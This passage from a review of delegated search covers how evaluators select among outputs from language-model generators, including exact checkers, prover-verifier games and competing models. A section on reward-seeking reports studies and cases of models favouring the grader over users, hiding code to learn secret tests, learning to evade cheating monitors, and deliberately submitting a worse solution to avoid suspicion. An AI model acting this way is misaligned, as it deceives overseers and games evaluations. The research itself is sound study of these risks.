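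If the evaluator is too weak, it may be better to improve the generator. In *Test-Time Self-Play*, Yoshiyama, Ashirmatov and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-8B invent practice problems related to a difficult programming task and train on them before it tried the task. The model could check its practice answers by running code, and the training raised accuracy by 35 percentage points without any evaluator for the original task. The method beat the alternatives they tested at every level of evaluator accuracy, and by the most when the evaluator was weakest. It did not help when the original model almost never produced a correct answer.

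Some of their artificial evaluators rejected 25, 50 or 75 percent of wrong programs. If a generator is right 30 percent of the time and the evaluator accepts every correct program, the success formula gives maximum success rates of 36, 46 and 63 percent at these three levels. Rejecting the last quarter of wrong programs would add 37 percentage points, more than the 33 points gained by rejecting the first three quarters.

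### Exact checkers

An exact checker rejects every wrong answer, so *f* is zero and the ceiling disappears, no matter how subtle the generator's mistakes are or how much stronger it is than the checker.

Sunkaraneni and colleagues compared an exact checking program with a panel of language-model judges for selecting among five generated plans in Blocksworld, a planning puzzle about stacking blocks. The first plan was correct for 59.5 percent of puzzles, and selection by either method raised this to 99.0 percent. Generating and judging the plans used 114 million tokens with the panel, compared with 18 million with the program. Stopping at the first valid plan would have used 6 million.

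On harder problems, a judge may not match an exact checker. In the same study, Goedel-Prover-V2-8B wrote five formal proofs for each of 164 problems, and a language model chose one without seeing the proof checker Lean's verdicts. Success rose from 19.5 to 25.0 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. Choosing with Lean's verdicts would have raised it to 32.3 percent, the share of problems with at least one valid proof.

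With an exact checker, the only limit is coverage, since more attempts do not help with problems the generator can never solve. A stronger generator can then only help, because it can solve more problems and the checker still catches all its mistakes.

However, exact checkers exist in few areas. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* lists formal proofs, running programs and the rules of games. Even there, the checker may not test what the user cares about. *Flood and Harvest* (2026) studies a generator that sees examples of valuable mathematical statements, tries to produce the full range of them, and can use a perfect checker to find out whether any statement is valid. The paper proves that if the goal is impossible without the checker, it remains impossible with it, because many valid statements are trivial. An evaluator that wants interesting theorems still has to judge which ones are interesting,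 and its errors in that judgement still limit selection.

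## Whether language models choose outputs to suit the evaluator

In the experiments on stronger generators, a wrong answer passes when the generator makes a mistake and the evaluator misses it. In the cherry-picking and pandering models, the generator deliberately withholds a better answer. Those models apply to a language model only if it selects its outputs to serve an aim of its own or to suit the evaluator.

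### Sampling, habit and strategy

An output that suits the evaluator more than it should can come about in three ways:

- **Sampling without an aim.** The generator draws answers, and some wrong ones happen to pass. This is open sampling, and the success formula describes it. Over-optimisation can still occur, because the evaluator itself picks out the answers it overrates.
- **A trained habit.** Training against an evaluator has taught the model to produce whatever that evaluator rated highly, such as a confident tone. The model has a fixed *y*, in the language of delegated search, but doesn't adjust to a new acceptance rule.
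- **A strategy.** The model has some internal representation of its evaluator and changes its output when its beliefs about the evaluator change. Only this case fits the full theory, in which the generator responds to the acceptance rule.

Whether a threshold works depends on whether generators choose their proposals strategically or out of habit. The table extends the earlier example of four candidates with values spread evenly between 0 and 1 to include generators that propose their favourite whatever the rule is.

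| Generator | Evaluator's payoff with no threshold | With a threshold of 0.60 |
|---|---|---|
| Opposed, adapts to the rule | 0.20 | 0.65 |
| Opposed, ignores the rule | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| Indifferent, adapts to the rule | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Indifferent, ignores the rule | 0.50 | 0.32 |

The threshold protects the evaluator against an opposed generator that adapts, but it leaves almost no payoff if the generator keeps proposing the same kind of answer and the evaluator keeps rejecting it. Kleinberg and Kleinberg's guarantee therefore depends on the generator being strategic. If the generator isn't strategic, the evaluator can still use a threshold as long as it can request another answer after a rejection. This takes an average of 2.5 searches with the indifferent generator and 39 with the opposed one.

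### How training produces habits

Training can spread a trait that nobody meant to reward. Suppose one round of training multiplies the probability of each output by a factor *w*, which averages 1 and is higher for outputs with higher rewards. If *z* measures some trait of an output, its average changes by

E[*wz*] − E[*z*] = Cov(*w*, *z*)

This is a simple form of the Price equation from evolutionary biology. The trait becomes more common whenever it is positively correlated with reward, even if it does nothing to earn the reward. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) illustrates this with a small artificial model in which reward depends only on a hidden quality of each action. During training, a trait spread if it was positively correlated with that quality and declined if the correlation was negative, although the reward function was the same in both cases. A trait that no output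 displayed could not spread.

For example, suppose 20 percent of a model's answers sound confident, and a judge accepts 60 percent of those and 50 percent of the rest. If each round of training scales the share of each kind of answer in proportion to its acceptance rate, the odds of a confident answer grow by a factor of 1.2 per round. The share of confident answers rises to 23 percent after one round, 61 percent after ten and 91 percent after 20.

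Selection at test time has the effect of only one such round. If the model is fixed and the judge picks at random among the answers it accepts, 23 percent of the selected answers will be confident, and that share will stay the same as the model answers more questions.

Real training seems to follow a similar pattern. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) used an equation of this type to predict how behaviours would change during reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores that a grader gives its outputs. The prediction depends on how common a behaviour is at the start and how far its rewards exceed those of the alternatives. The report compares predicted and actual gains in reward across 318 training runs, after fitting the equation's learning constant to a single run. A developer could therefore estimate in advance which behaviours a grader will encourage, provided they already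 appear in some outputs.

*The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (Lovén, Do and colleagues, 2026) studies the kind of generator that Lovén and Tarkoma describe, which gains from both accuracy and approval. If the chance of approval rises one-for-one with stated confidence, the generator maximizes its payoff under the Brier score by overstating its confidence by *w*_A/(2*w*_C), where *w*_A and *w*_C are the weights on approval and accuracy. With approval weighted a fifth as heavily as accuracy, it would report 60 percent when its true chance of success is 50 percent. Lovén and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, gradient training also moves a model away from honest reports, so exaggeration that looks strategic may be a habit learned in training, with no reasoning about approval. Their experiment used 540 configurations of best-of-*N* and confirmed all five of their hypotheses.

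Penalizing a model when an imperfect monitor catches it cheating can teach it to cheat in ways the monitor misses, as Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*.

### When training favours a strategy

A language model could earn high rewards by learning a separate habit for each kind of task, or by learning one general strategy of working out what the grader rewards. *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to argue that more varied training favours the general strategy, even if it is very rare at first.

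Training on more kinds of task can favour a general strategy over narrow habits. Suppose that, compared with ordinary behaviour before training, a general strategy that works on every kind of task is 10,000 times rarer and a narrow habit that works on only one kind is ten times rarer. Each training update raises the odds of any method that works on the current task by 10 percent. After 100 updates on one kind of task, the narrow habit accounts for 99.8 percent of outputs and the general strategy for 0.1 percent. If the same 100 updates are spread evenly over ten kinds of task, each narrow habit benefits from only ten of them, while the general strategy benefits from all 100 and accounts for 52 percent of outputs.

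Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, offers a more formal theory, Trait Selection Decomposition, which measures how much different training pressures contribute to the spread of a trait. The theory predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. If this is right, the broad training that makes a model useful for many tasks also makes it more likely to be a strategic generator.

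### Changing what a model believes about its grader

When the grader rewards what users want, a model that aims to satisfy the grader behaves like one that aims to help users. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) distinguish these models by giving a model false beliefs that put the grader and the users in conflict. They call a model *reward-seeking* to the extent that it represents its grader and its beliefs about the grader guide its behaviour.

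The method has three steps:

1. Write thousands of artificial documents, such as news articles and company memos, that describe what two parties prefer. In one set, the grader rewards one way of building a list in Python and users prefer another. In a second set, the preferences are reversed.
2. Train one copy of the model on each set. The documents describe only what the parties prefer, not how AI models behave, so the model can't simply imitate an example.
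3. Give both copies the same programming tasks and compare how often they use each style.

If *R* is how often a copy uses style *f*, the result is the gap

*R*(grader prefers *f*, users prefer the alternative) − *R*(grader prefers the alternative, users prefer *f*)

A positive gap means the model follows the grader when the grader and users disagree. In the main results, the researchers convert both rates to log-odds before subtracting, so that rates close to 0 or 100 percent don't hide an effect. The documents have to describe both parties' preferences because a model that learns only what the grader likes may assume that users like it too. The researchers avoided stating the preferences in the prompt because models sometimes recognise this as a test. When they did state them to GPT-5.5, the model treated the contrast as a test and submitted the code that users would prefer.

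Højmark and colleagues checked the method by training three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to please the grader, the users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version had learned to please.

They then applied it to OpenAI's o3 at several stages of a capabilities-only reinforcement learning run with no safety training. Across 14 programming evaluations, later versions increasingly followed the grader over users or leadership. When the documents set two other parties against each other, such as users and leadership, the gap changed comparatively little. Further training therefore made the model more sensitive to the grader in particular.

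In another test, the model had to choose between keeping a promise to be honest with a supervisor and breaking it to complete a task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards completing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

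The late version was more honest than the early one when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. An evaluator that tested it only under those conditions would have concluded that training had improved it.

Training gpt-oss-120b to cheat on software tests had a similar effect, raising the average shift in favour of the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points.

These results are good evidence that the models acted strategically, because habits alone would not reverse when only a belief about the grader changes. However, the results come from unfinished versions of o3, and Højmark and colleagues limit their conclusions to the kinds of task they tested.

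### What a reward-seeking model would propose

In the cherry-picking model, the generator prefers some acceptable proposals to others. A reward-seeking language model whose only goal is approval has no such preference, because every proposal that passes gives it the same payoff *y*.

Such a generator may do little harm when it only picks from candidates it already has. Suppose the moderate generator from the earlier examples, with the same evaluator (*p* = 0.6, *t* = 0.9, *f* = 0.3), privately finds eight candidates, can predict which will pass, and proposes one of those at random. The evaluator ends up with a wrong answer 18 percent of the time, the same as under open sampling and far below the 64 percent for a hostile private search.

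The risk is greater if the model searches for answers that exploit the evaluator's weaknesses, because these may be easier to find than correct ones. Højmark and colleagues describe a case from the evaluation organisation METR, in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a task's secret tests. A model that does this raises the false-accept rate *f*, so an estimate of *f* from ordinary answers would be too low.

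The paper also cites a case closer to strategic proposing in the economists' sense, in which a model held back a candidate because of how it expected the evaluator to react. According to Anthropic's documentation, a Claude Mythos model gained unauthorised access to the correct solution for a task, then deliberately submitted a worse one because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

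It is unclear how often models reason about their graders. On evaluations designed to bring out this reasoning, two versions of o3 reasoned explicitly about the grader in 30 to 32 percent of transcripts and took actions aimed at it in 39 to 42 percent. Models can also consider the grader without mentioning it in their written reasoning. A monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity found signs of grader awareness in about 5 percent of sampled training episodes, in cases where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading.

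### Reasons to doubt that strategic proposing is common

Selection at test time usually involves a model whose weights are fixed. Rejecting its answers doesn't change how it generates them, so best-of-*N* can't turn an ordinary sampler into a strategic generator, however large *N* is. This is a good reason to treat most best-of-*N* systems as open sampling.

The argument doesn't rule out strategies the model learned earlier, when developers trained it against a similar grader. It also fails if a company uses the accepted answers to train its next model, because each generation then adds another round of selection. An agent that sees its rejections within a single task could also adapt, without any change to its weights.

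Reinforcement learning doesn't always make a model reward-seeking either. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (December 2026) repeated the test on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. This suggests that the effect depends on how developers train a model, but it doesn't refute the findings on o3, since the two models and their training differ in many ways.

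Models also differ in how often they cheat. METR's detected cheating rate for GPT-5.6 Sol was the highest of any public model it had evaluated with the same agent software. A user deciding how much protection is necessary should therefore look for measurements of the specific model. But a cheating rate isn't enough to establish whether a model is strategic, because a model may cheat out of habit, and a strategic model may behave well when it recognises that it is being tested.

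### What would show strategic proposing

The clearest evidence would come from an experiment that changes the model's beliefs about the evaluator while keeping its candidate answers the same. Researchers could train two copies of a model to hold opposite beliefs about which errors the evaluator tends to miss. They would then have the model write eight answers, grade the answers themselves, and ask each copy to submit one of the eight.

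| Kind of generator | Expected result |
|---|---|
| No aim | Both copies submit answers of the same average quality as a random draw |
| Trained habit | Both copies favour the same kind of answer, whatever they believe |
| Strategy | Each copy submits more wrong answers of the kind it believes the evaluator will miss, even when a correct answer is available |

Fixing the candidates matters because a belief could otherwise change what the model writes as well as what it selects. The model also has to be able to identify the correct answer, or it might submit a wrong one by mistake. With 300 trials per copy, about as many as in the promise experiment, a difference of eight percentage points would usually be enough to rule out chance.

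The same design could distinguish the economic models. If the language model cherry-picks, it should submit harmful answers less often when it believes the evaluator can judge more of the submissions. If it panders, it should switch to safer-looking answers when it believes the evaluator has a good fallback, even if the evaluator's ability to judge stays the same.

### Prover-verifier games

Developers can also train a generator to produce answers that a weaker evaluator can check. In a *prover-verifier game*, a prover writes solutions and a smaller verifier estimates whether each one is correct. The prover must sometimes be helpful and sometimes "sneaky", meaning it tries to get a wrong answer accepted. The verifier learns from both kinds of solution, so its training includes deliberate attempts to deceive it.

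Kirchner and colleagues applied this approach to school mathematics problems in 2024. It made solutions easier to check but reduced accuracy to 60 percent, compared with 80 percent for a model trained only to be correct. They called this loss the legibility tax.

Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, avoid most of the loss by splitting the work between two models. A solver learns only to find correct answers, and a translator then rewrites each solution in a form that the verifier can check. The translator has a faithful role, in which it must keep the solver's answer, and a sneaky role, in which it sees the correct answer and must argue convincingly for a different one. It always gets a higher reward for staying in its role than for leaving it, and within each role its reward is higher when the verifier is more convinced.

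The verifier moves first, like an evaluator that commits to an acceptance rule, and the translator responds. Kim and Lee prove that every equilibrium of this game has three properties:

- **Faithfulness:** the faithful translator always keeps the solver's answer.
- **Completeness:** the verifier fully accepts every correct solution from the faithful translator.
- **Soundness:** the verifier gives a score of zero to every possible wrong solution.

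Soundness is the most important property for delegation. Kim and Lee prove it by noting that a perfect verifier would make no errors, so the optimal strategy for a verifier that moves first also makes none. If a wrong solution could still score above zero, the sneaky translator would switch to it and cause an error. At equilibrium, *f* is therefore zero even against a generator that searches for solutions the verifier misjudges. Among the evaluators discussed so far, only exact checkers meet this standard.

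The equilibrium doesn't make the solver right more often. If the solver is wrong, the faithful translator presents a wrong answer and the verifier rejects it.

Kim and Lee tested the method with Llama-2-7b as solver and translator and Qwen2-1.5B as verifier, which are small, older models. Accuracy on 1,024 school mathematics problems was as follows:

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
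| Solver trained only for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Single prover, similar to the 2024 method | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer in 99.8 percent of cases. In the second round of training, the sneaky translator needed more steps to find convincing wrong solutions, which suggests that the verifier had become harder to fool. The comparison with the single prover may overstate the benefit of dividing the work. Kim and Lee acknowledge that the single prover's accuracy could also have been low because it did not reason before writing its proof. They did not test whether people found the translated solutions easier to check.

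Training also cannot deliver everything the theorem guarantees. The theorem assumes that training could produce a perfect verifier, which is doubtful when the verifier is much weaker than the generator. In practice, the verifier learns to reject only the deceptions that the sneaky translator finds, so a more capable generator might find others. The verifier's size also seems to matter. In a preliminary experiment with a verifier a third of the size (0.5 billion parameters), Kim and Lee saw little improvement in how easy the solutions were to follow.

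## Whether several proposals or several generators help

An evaluator that can't trust a single proposal can require one generator to show several candidates, or ask several generators for one each. Relying on one generator can backfire if it shows too few of its candidates, and using several helps less if they share aims or mistakes.

### Menus from one generator

Kleinberg and Kleinberg proved that a list adds nothing to a single proposal when the evaluator can judge proposals and commit to a rule. In the cherry-picking model, the evaluator often can't judge proposals and hasn't committed to a rule, so a list can change the outcome. Ali and colleagues extend that model to an evaluator that requires a menu of a fixed size, from which it may accept one candidate or none. US federal hiring used to have such a requirement, the "rule of three", under which a central office gave the hiring manager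 three candidates to choose from.

In their main example, a candidate is worth *y* to the generator and 2 − *y* to the evaluator, and *y* averages 1. If the evaluator can never judge candidates, it picks blindly from a menu that the generator fills with its favourites. With a menu of two, a blind pick has an average *y* 0.5 lower than that of the generator's single favourite, so the evaluator can accept when the generator has up to six candidates instead of three.

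The next table covers the earlier case of eight candidates and an evaluator that can judge them a quarter of the time. When it can judge, it sees the value of every candidate on the menu and picks the best. The first row comes from the paper, and the other payoffs were calculated from the model's assumptions.

| Candidates shown | Chance of agreement | Generator's payoff | Evaluator's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
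| 1 | 34% | 0.58 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 25% | 0.34 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 99% | 1.68 | 0.31 |
| All 8 | 100% | 0.78 | 1.22 |

Agreement is less likely with a menu of two proposals than with a single proposal. With one proposal, the generator has to choose between satisfying an evaluator that can judge and exploiting one that can't. With two, it can do both by pairing a barely acceptable candidate with one that it prefers but that harms the evaluator. An evaluator that can't judge then does best to reject the whole menu, which hurts the generator. The evaluator still gains overall, because whenever it can judge, it finds the acceptable candidate, even in cases where a single proposal would have been harmful.

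With a menu of three proposals, the generator's favourites average 1.88, so even the worst menu is worth 0.12 to an evaluator that picks blindly. An evaluator that can't judge the proposals therefore always accepts.

In a large search, the share of candidates on the menu is what matters. In this example, the share *b* of candidates that the generator ranks highest has an average *y* of 1 + ln(1/*b*), which is below 2 only if *b* is more than 1/e, or about 37 percent. A menu of three out of eight candidates is just broad enough, but three out of 100 would be far too few. Ali and colleagues prove more generally that when the evaluator can't judge, it always accepts if the menu is broad enough and never accepts if the menu is too narrow.

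By analogy, if a reasoning model considers hundreds of approaches and has aims of its own, a user who asks for its three best answers may have little more reason to trust them than a single answer. The user also can't tell how many approaches the model considered. Three short, separate runs may be safer than three answers chosen from one long search, because the model has fewer candidates to choose from in each run.

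The analogy is weaker if the user can judge some answers on the menu but not others. Ali and colleagues assume that the evaluator can judge either the whole menu or none of it, and they note that the conclusions change if its ability to judge each candidate is independent of its ability to judge the others. If it had a one-in-four chance of being able to judge each candidate, it could judge at least one of three 58 percent of the time, and this chance approaches 100 percent as the menu grows.

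### Competition between generators

Hajiaghayi, Rezaei and Shin (2023) study competing generators in *Delegating to Multiple Agents*. Each generator proposes one candidate, the evaluator picks the one it values most, and only the generator that proposed it gains anything.

The generator in the first example has candidates with values (*x*, *y*) of (2, 9), (7, 5) and (10, 1). If it is alone and the evaluator accepts anything, it proposes the candidate worth 2 to the evaluator. If a rival with candidates (3, 7) and (6, 4) joins, and each generator can see what the other has found, the first generator can no longer win with (2, 9). It proposes (7, 5) instead, and the evaluator gets 7. If the rival also had a candidate worth 8 to the evaluator, the first generator would have to propose the one worth 10 to win.

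In general, the evaluator gets at least the value of the best candidate held by the second-best generator. Suppose each generator has four candidates with values spread evenly between 0 and 1, and its objective is to minimize the value the evaluator gets. With one such generator and no threshold, the evaluator would get 0.20 on average. With two competing generators it would get at least 0.71, or 80 percent of the benchmark, and with ten it would get at least 97 percent of the benchmark.

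The evaluator needs to know the distribution of values for this when there is only one generator, but not when there are several, because each generator's proposal then has to beat its rivals' proposals instead of a threshold.

However, competition helps the evaluator little if one generator is much better than the rest. If its worst candidate beats everything its rivals have, it can propose that candidate and still win. Hajiaghayi and colleagues also study *symmetric* generators, which draw the same number of candidates from the same distribution. With two symmetric generators, the evaluator falls short of the benchmark by at most half of the largest possible value. With more generators, this bound falls towards 37 percent of that value. The loss is greatest when valuable candidates are so rare that often only one generator has one, so no rival forces it to propose that candidate.

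### What the generators know about each other

Competition can also fail if the generators can't see each other's candidates. Suppose each of two generators has a 50 percent chance of finding nothing, and otherwise finds two candidates with values (10, 1) and (2, 9). The evaluator breaks ties in favour of generator A.

If both generators find candidates and each knows the other has, neither can safely propose the one worth 2, because the other could win with the one worth 10, so the evaluator gets 10. If only one generator finds candidates, it proposes the one worth 2. Overall, the evaluator averages 3.5.

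If neither generator knows what the other has found, both propose the candidate worth 2. Generator B still wins when A has nothing, which happens half the time, so it expects 4.5. The better candidate could earn it at most 1. The evaluator averages only 1.5. Hajiaghayi and colleagues compare this to sealed-bid auctions, where bidders offer less than an item is worth to them because they might win anyway. They prove that the evaluator's loss can be close to the largest possible when the generators have many candidates and strongly opposed interests.

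An evaluator that knows the distribution can solve the problem by setting a threshold. In this example, it could refuse anything worth less than 10 and get 7.5 on average, which equals the benchmark.

Hajiaghayi and colleagues have a more positive result for generators whose interests are unrelated to the evaluator's. If all values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, every generator can propose the candidate that is best for the evaluator, and when there are many generators, none could gain more than about 0.39 by changing its strategy. But a gain of 0.39 is large on that scale, so the result is most relevant to generators that follow instructions unless they have a strong reason not to.

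### Many symmetric generators

An evaluator that can set a suitable threshold gets almost the full benchmark from symmetric generators that can't see each other's candidates, if there are enough of them. Bechtel and Dughmi (2025), in *Efficient Multi-Agent Delegated Search*, prove that with *k* such generators the evaluator's loss shrinks at least as fast as (ln *k*)/*k*, up to a constant factor, and that in the worst case it can't shrink faster than 1/*k*.

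The gain doesn't depend on rivalry between generators, since Bechtel and Dughmi obtain the same guarantee for generators that try only to harm the evaluator while keeping some chance of winning. In the table, each generator has four candidates spread evenly between 0 and 1 and proposes the worst one that passes the threshold. The last column shows the result if a single generator held all the candidates and the evaluator chose the best threshold for that case.

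| Generators | Best threshold | Evaluator's payoff | Share of benchmark | Share if one generator held all candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 82% | 82% |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 91% | 85% |
| 5 | 0.79 | 0.92 | 97% | 90% |
| 10 | 0.86 | 0.97 | 99% | 93% |

Part of the improvement comes from having more candidates, which lets the evaluator set a higher threshold. The rest comes from dividing the candidates among several generators, because the evaluator then receives several acceptable proposals and can take the best.

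Without symmetry, the guarantee falls to one half for any number of generators, since one of them may hold everything of value. Bechtel and Dughmi show that assigning the possible options to generators at random also restores the stronger guarantee. Symmetry may be the easiest condition to meet with language models, because copies of a model given the same prompt sample from the same distribution.

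### What collusion would do

These results assume that the generators act separately. In the full version of their paper (2024), Bechtel and Dughmi state that the generators can communicate only with the evaluator and can't collude. A group that colluded perfectly would be equivalent to one generator with all the candidates.

Collusion does limited harm if the evaluator uses a threshold. In the table, ten colluding generators would reduce the evaluator's share from 99 to 93 percent if it expected collusion and raised its threshold. In the worst case, it could still secure half of the benchmark. Without a threshold, collusion could do far more harm, because the ten generators could agree to propose only the worst of their 40 candidates. That candidate is worth 0.02 on average, compared with the 0.95 or more that open competition would give.

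Several copies of one model may compete poorly even if they don't communicate. The theorem about the second-best generator requires each generator to prefer that its own proposal win. Copies that share an aim may have no such preference, and so no incentive to improve on each other's proposals. A threshold would still help, because each copy has to propose something acceptable in case the others have nothing. But copies that reason alike could each withhold any proposal that was too good, expecting another copy to have a worse one that still passed. So an evaluator that relies on copies should probably use a threshold and prevent them from exchanging messages. These are inferences from the theory, and they matter only if the model is strategic.

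### Competition between AI providers

Providers have a clearer reason to compete than copies of one model do, because they lose customers to each other. In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025) ask when competition between providers with different aims serves a user as well as a single, perfectly aligned AI would. In their model, each provider commits to how its AI will converse. The user then talks to the AIs and chooses an action. The action's value depends on facts that the AIs have more information about than the user does.

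Their main condition concerns the mix of aims. Let *u*(*a*, *s*) be the user's payoff from action *a* when the facts are *s*, and *U*ᵢ(*a*, *s*) the payoff of provider *i*. There must be non-negative weights *w*ᵢ and a constant *c* such that, for every action and every set of facts,

|Σ *w*ᵢ*U*ᵢ(*a*, *s*) + *c* − *u*(*a*, *s*)| ≤ ε

In other words, some weighted combination of the providers' aims must come within ε of the user's, even if no single provider's aims do.

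The paper's example is a doctor who consults AIs sponsored by drug companies. Suppose there are two drugs, and each company cares about the patient's health but adds a bonus of 0.2 for its own drug. The average of the two payoffs is then health plus 0.1 for either drug. Adding the same 0.1 to both doesn't change which drug ranks higher, so the condition holds exactly. It fails if both companies also prefer prescribing a drug to prescribing nothing, because averaging doesn't remove a bias they share.

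Collina and colleagues prove three results under this condition:

- If a perfectly aligned AI could lead the user to the best action, the user also finds that action in every equilibrium between the competing providers.
- A less sophisticated user, who reports expectations truthfully and chooses with some randomness, does nearly as well as with an aligned AI. This requires that an aligned AI could teach the user roughly what each action is worth.
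- A user who tests all the providers and then uses only the best one also does nearly as well, with no further assumptions about who knows what.

The third result holds because the user's payoff is a weighted sum of the providers' payoffs, so any system better for the user would also benefit at least one provider. That provider could offer the better system and win the user. This may be the most useful of the three results for a weak evaluator, because the evaluator would have to measure each provider's average performance but not judge every answer.

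To test the condition, Collina and colleagues had a language model rate 1,000 ethical scenarios, then again with up to 100 reworded versions of the prompt. A weighted combination of the new ratings matched the original ratings much better than the ratings from any single reworded prompt did. They found the same pattern with film ratings and with people's answers to opinion surveys. But rewording a prompt produces fairly random differences, which tend to cancel out. Commercial models could have more biases in common, and the survey results are better evidence about those.

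*Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (2026) extends this approach to many users. One of its conditions requires every provider's payoff to be approximately a weighted sum of the users' payoffs, again with no negative weights. A weaker condition can also cover providers that care about how many users take a particular action.

### Generators that fail on the same questions

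A second generator helps most when it succeeds where the first one fails. In measurements from October 2026, Iyengar found that language models tend to fail on the same questions. The success rates of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B on 128 mathematics problems had a correlation of 0.80, and on 38 of them, both models succeeded less than 5 percent of the time. Mixing the two models raised success by 1.6 percentage points, compared with the roughly 5 points expected if their failures had been independent.

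Both models date from 2024, but software agents show a similar pattern. Of the 500 bugs in SWE-bench Verified, 26 were not fixed by any of the 175 systems whose results Iyengar examined, and 67 were each fixed by fewer than 5 percent of the systems.

Correlated solve rates don't by themselves violate the theorems' assumption that draws are independent once the question is fixed. Two models can do poorly on the same questions and still make independent attempts at each. The correlation mainly affects the evaluator's threshold. If the evaluator sets one threshold for all questions, based on average results, that threshold will be too high for every generator on the hard questions, and the evaluator may reject everything they propose.

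### When more judges lower precision

Judges also share mistakes. Iyengar found that a third of 11,015 wrong answers to MATH-500 problems fooled at least six of eight language-model judges. The judges accepted about half of the wrong answers on average, so if their errors had been independent, only about 15 percent would have fooled six or more.

When an evaluator takes a majority vote, the result for each answer depends on *q*, the chance that a randomly chosen judge accepts it. With enough votes, the majority accepts nearly every answer with a *q* above one half and rejects nearly every answer with a *q* below it. Voting therefore removes random errors but reinforces any mistake that most judges make.

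Extra votes lower the precision ceiling when they increase wrong acceptances by a larger factor than correct ones, which raises the ratio *f*/*t*. In Iyengar's example, 40 percent of candidates are correct. Of the wrong ones, 60 percent fool a judge three quarters of the time, and the rest fool a judge only 5 percent of the time. The effect of voting depends on how the judges treat correct answers:

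| How judges treat correct answers | Wrong answers accepted, one vote → many votes | Correct answers accepted, one vote → many votes | Precision ceiling, one vote → many votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always accept 90%, never accept the rest | 47% → 60% | 90% → 90% | 56% → 50% |
| Accept each one 60% of the time | 47% → 60% | 60% → 100% | 46% → 53% |

Voting makes the judges accept more wrong answers in both cases. In the second case it helps anyway, because it corrects even more of the mistaken rejections.

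This explains why nine votes helped on GPQA but not on MATH-500. On MATH-500, they raised the acceptance of wrong answers by about 5 percent and of correct answers by about 3 percent. They lowered the ceiling on 61 percent of the problems, although the average ceiling hardly changed. On GPQA, they cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter, and the average ceiling rose from 57 to 64 percent.

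### Judges that resemble the generator

Choosing a judge other than the generator may not be enough to avoid shared mistakes. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) shows that judges also favour models similar to them.

Their measure of similarity builds on how often two models are both right or both wrong. Accurate models agree often by chance. Two independent models that are each right 90 percent of the time would agree in this sense on 82 percent of questions (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). The basic measure is therefore

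(observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement)

If those two models agreed on 91 percent of questions, their similarity would be 0.5. Goel and colleagues refine this measure by counting two different wrong answers as a disagreement and using the probability each model gives to every option.

In one study, nine judge models decided whether answers from 39 models to difficult exam questions were correct, without seeing the reference answers. Judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, even after the researchers controlled for each model's accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B judged Qwen2.5-7B to be right 71 percent of the time and Llama-3.1-70B 67 percent, although the Llama model was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the questions (51 percent compared with 41).

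A judge of this kind could weaken competition between generators, because the generator that most resembles it could win with worse proposals. When all the proposals come from one generator, a judge similar to that generator is likely to have a higher false-accept rate, because the two tend to make the same mistakes.

Goel and colleagues also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. The models they tested date from 2025 or earlier, so it is unclear whether the trend has continued. If it has, a weaker judge that makes different mistakes could add more to a panel than another strong one, provided it is accurate enough to tell right answers from wrong ones.
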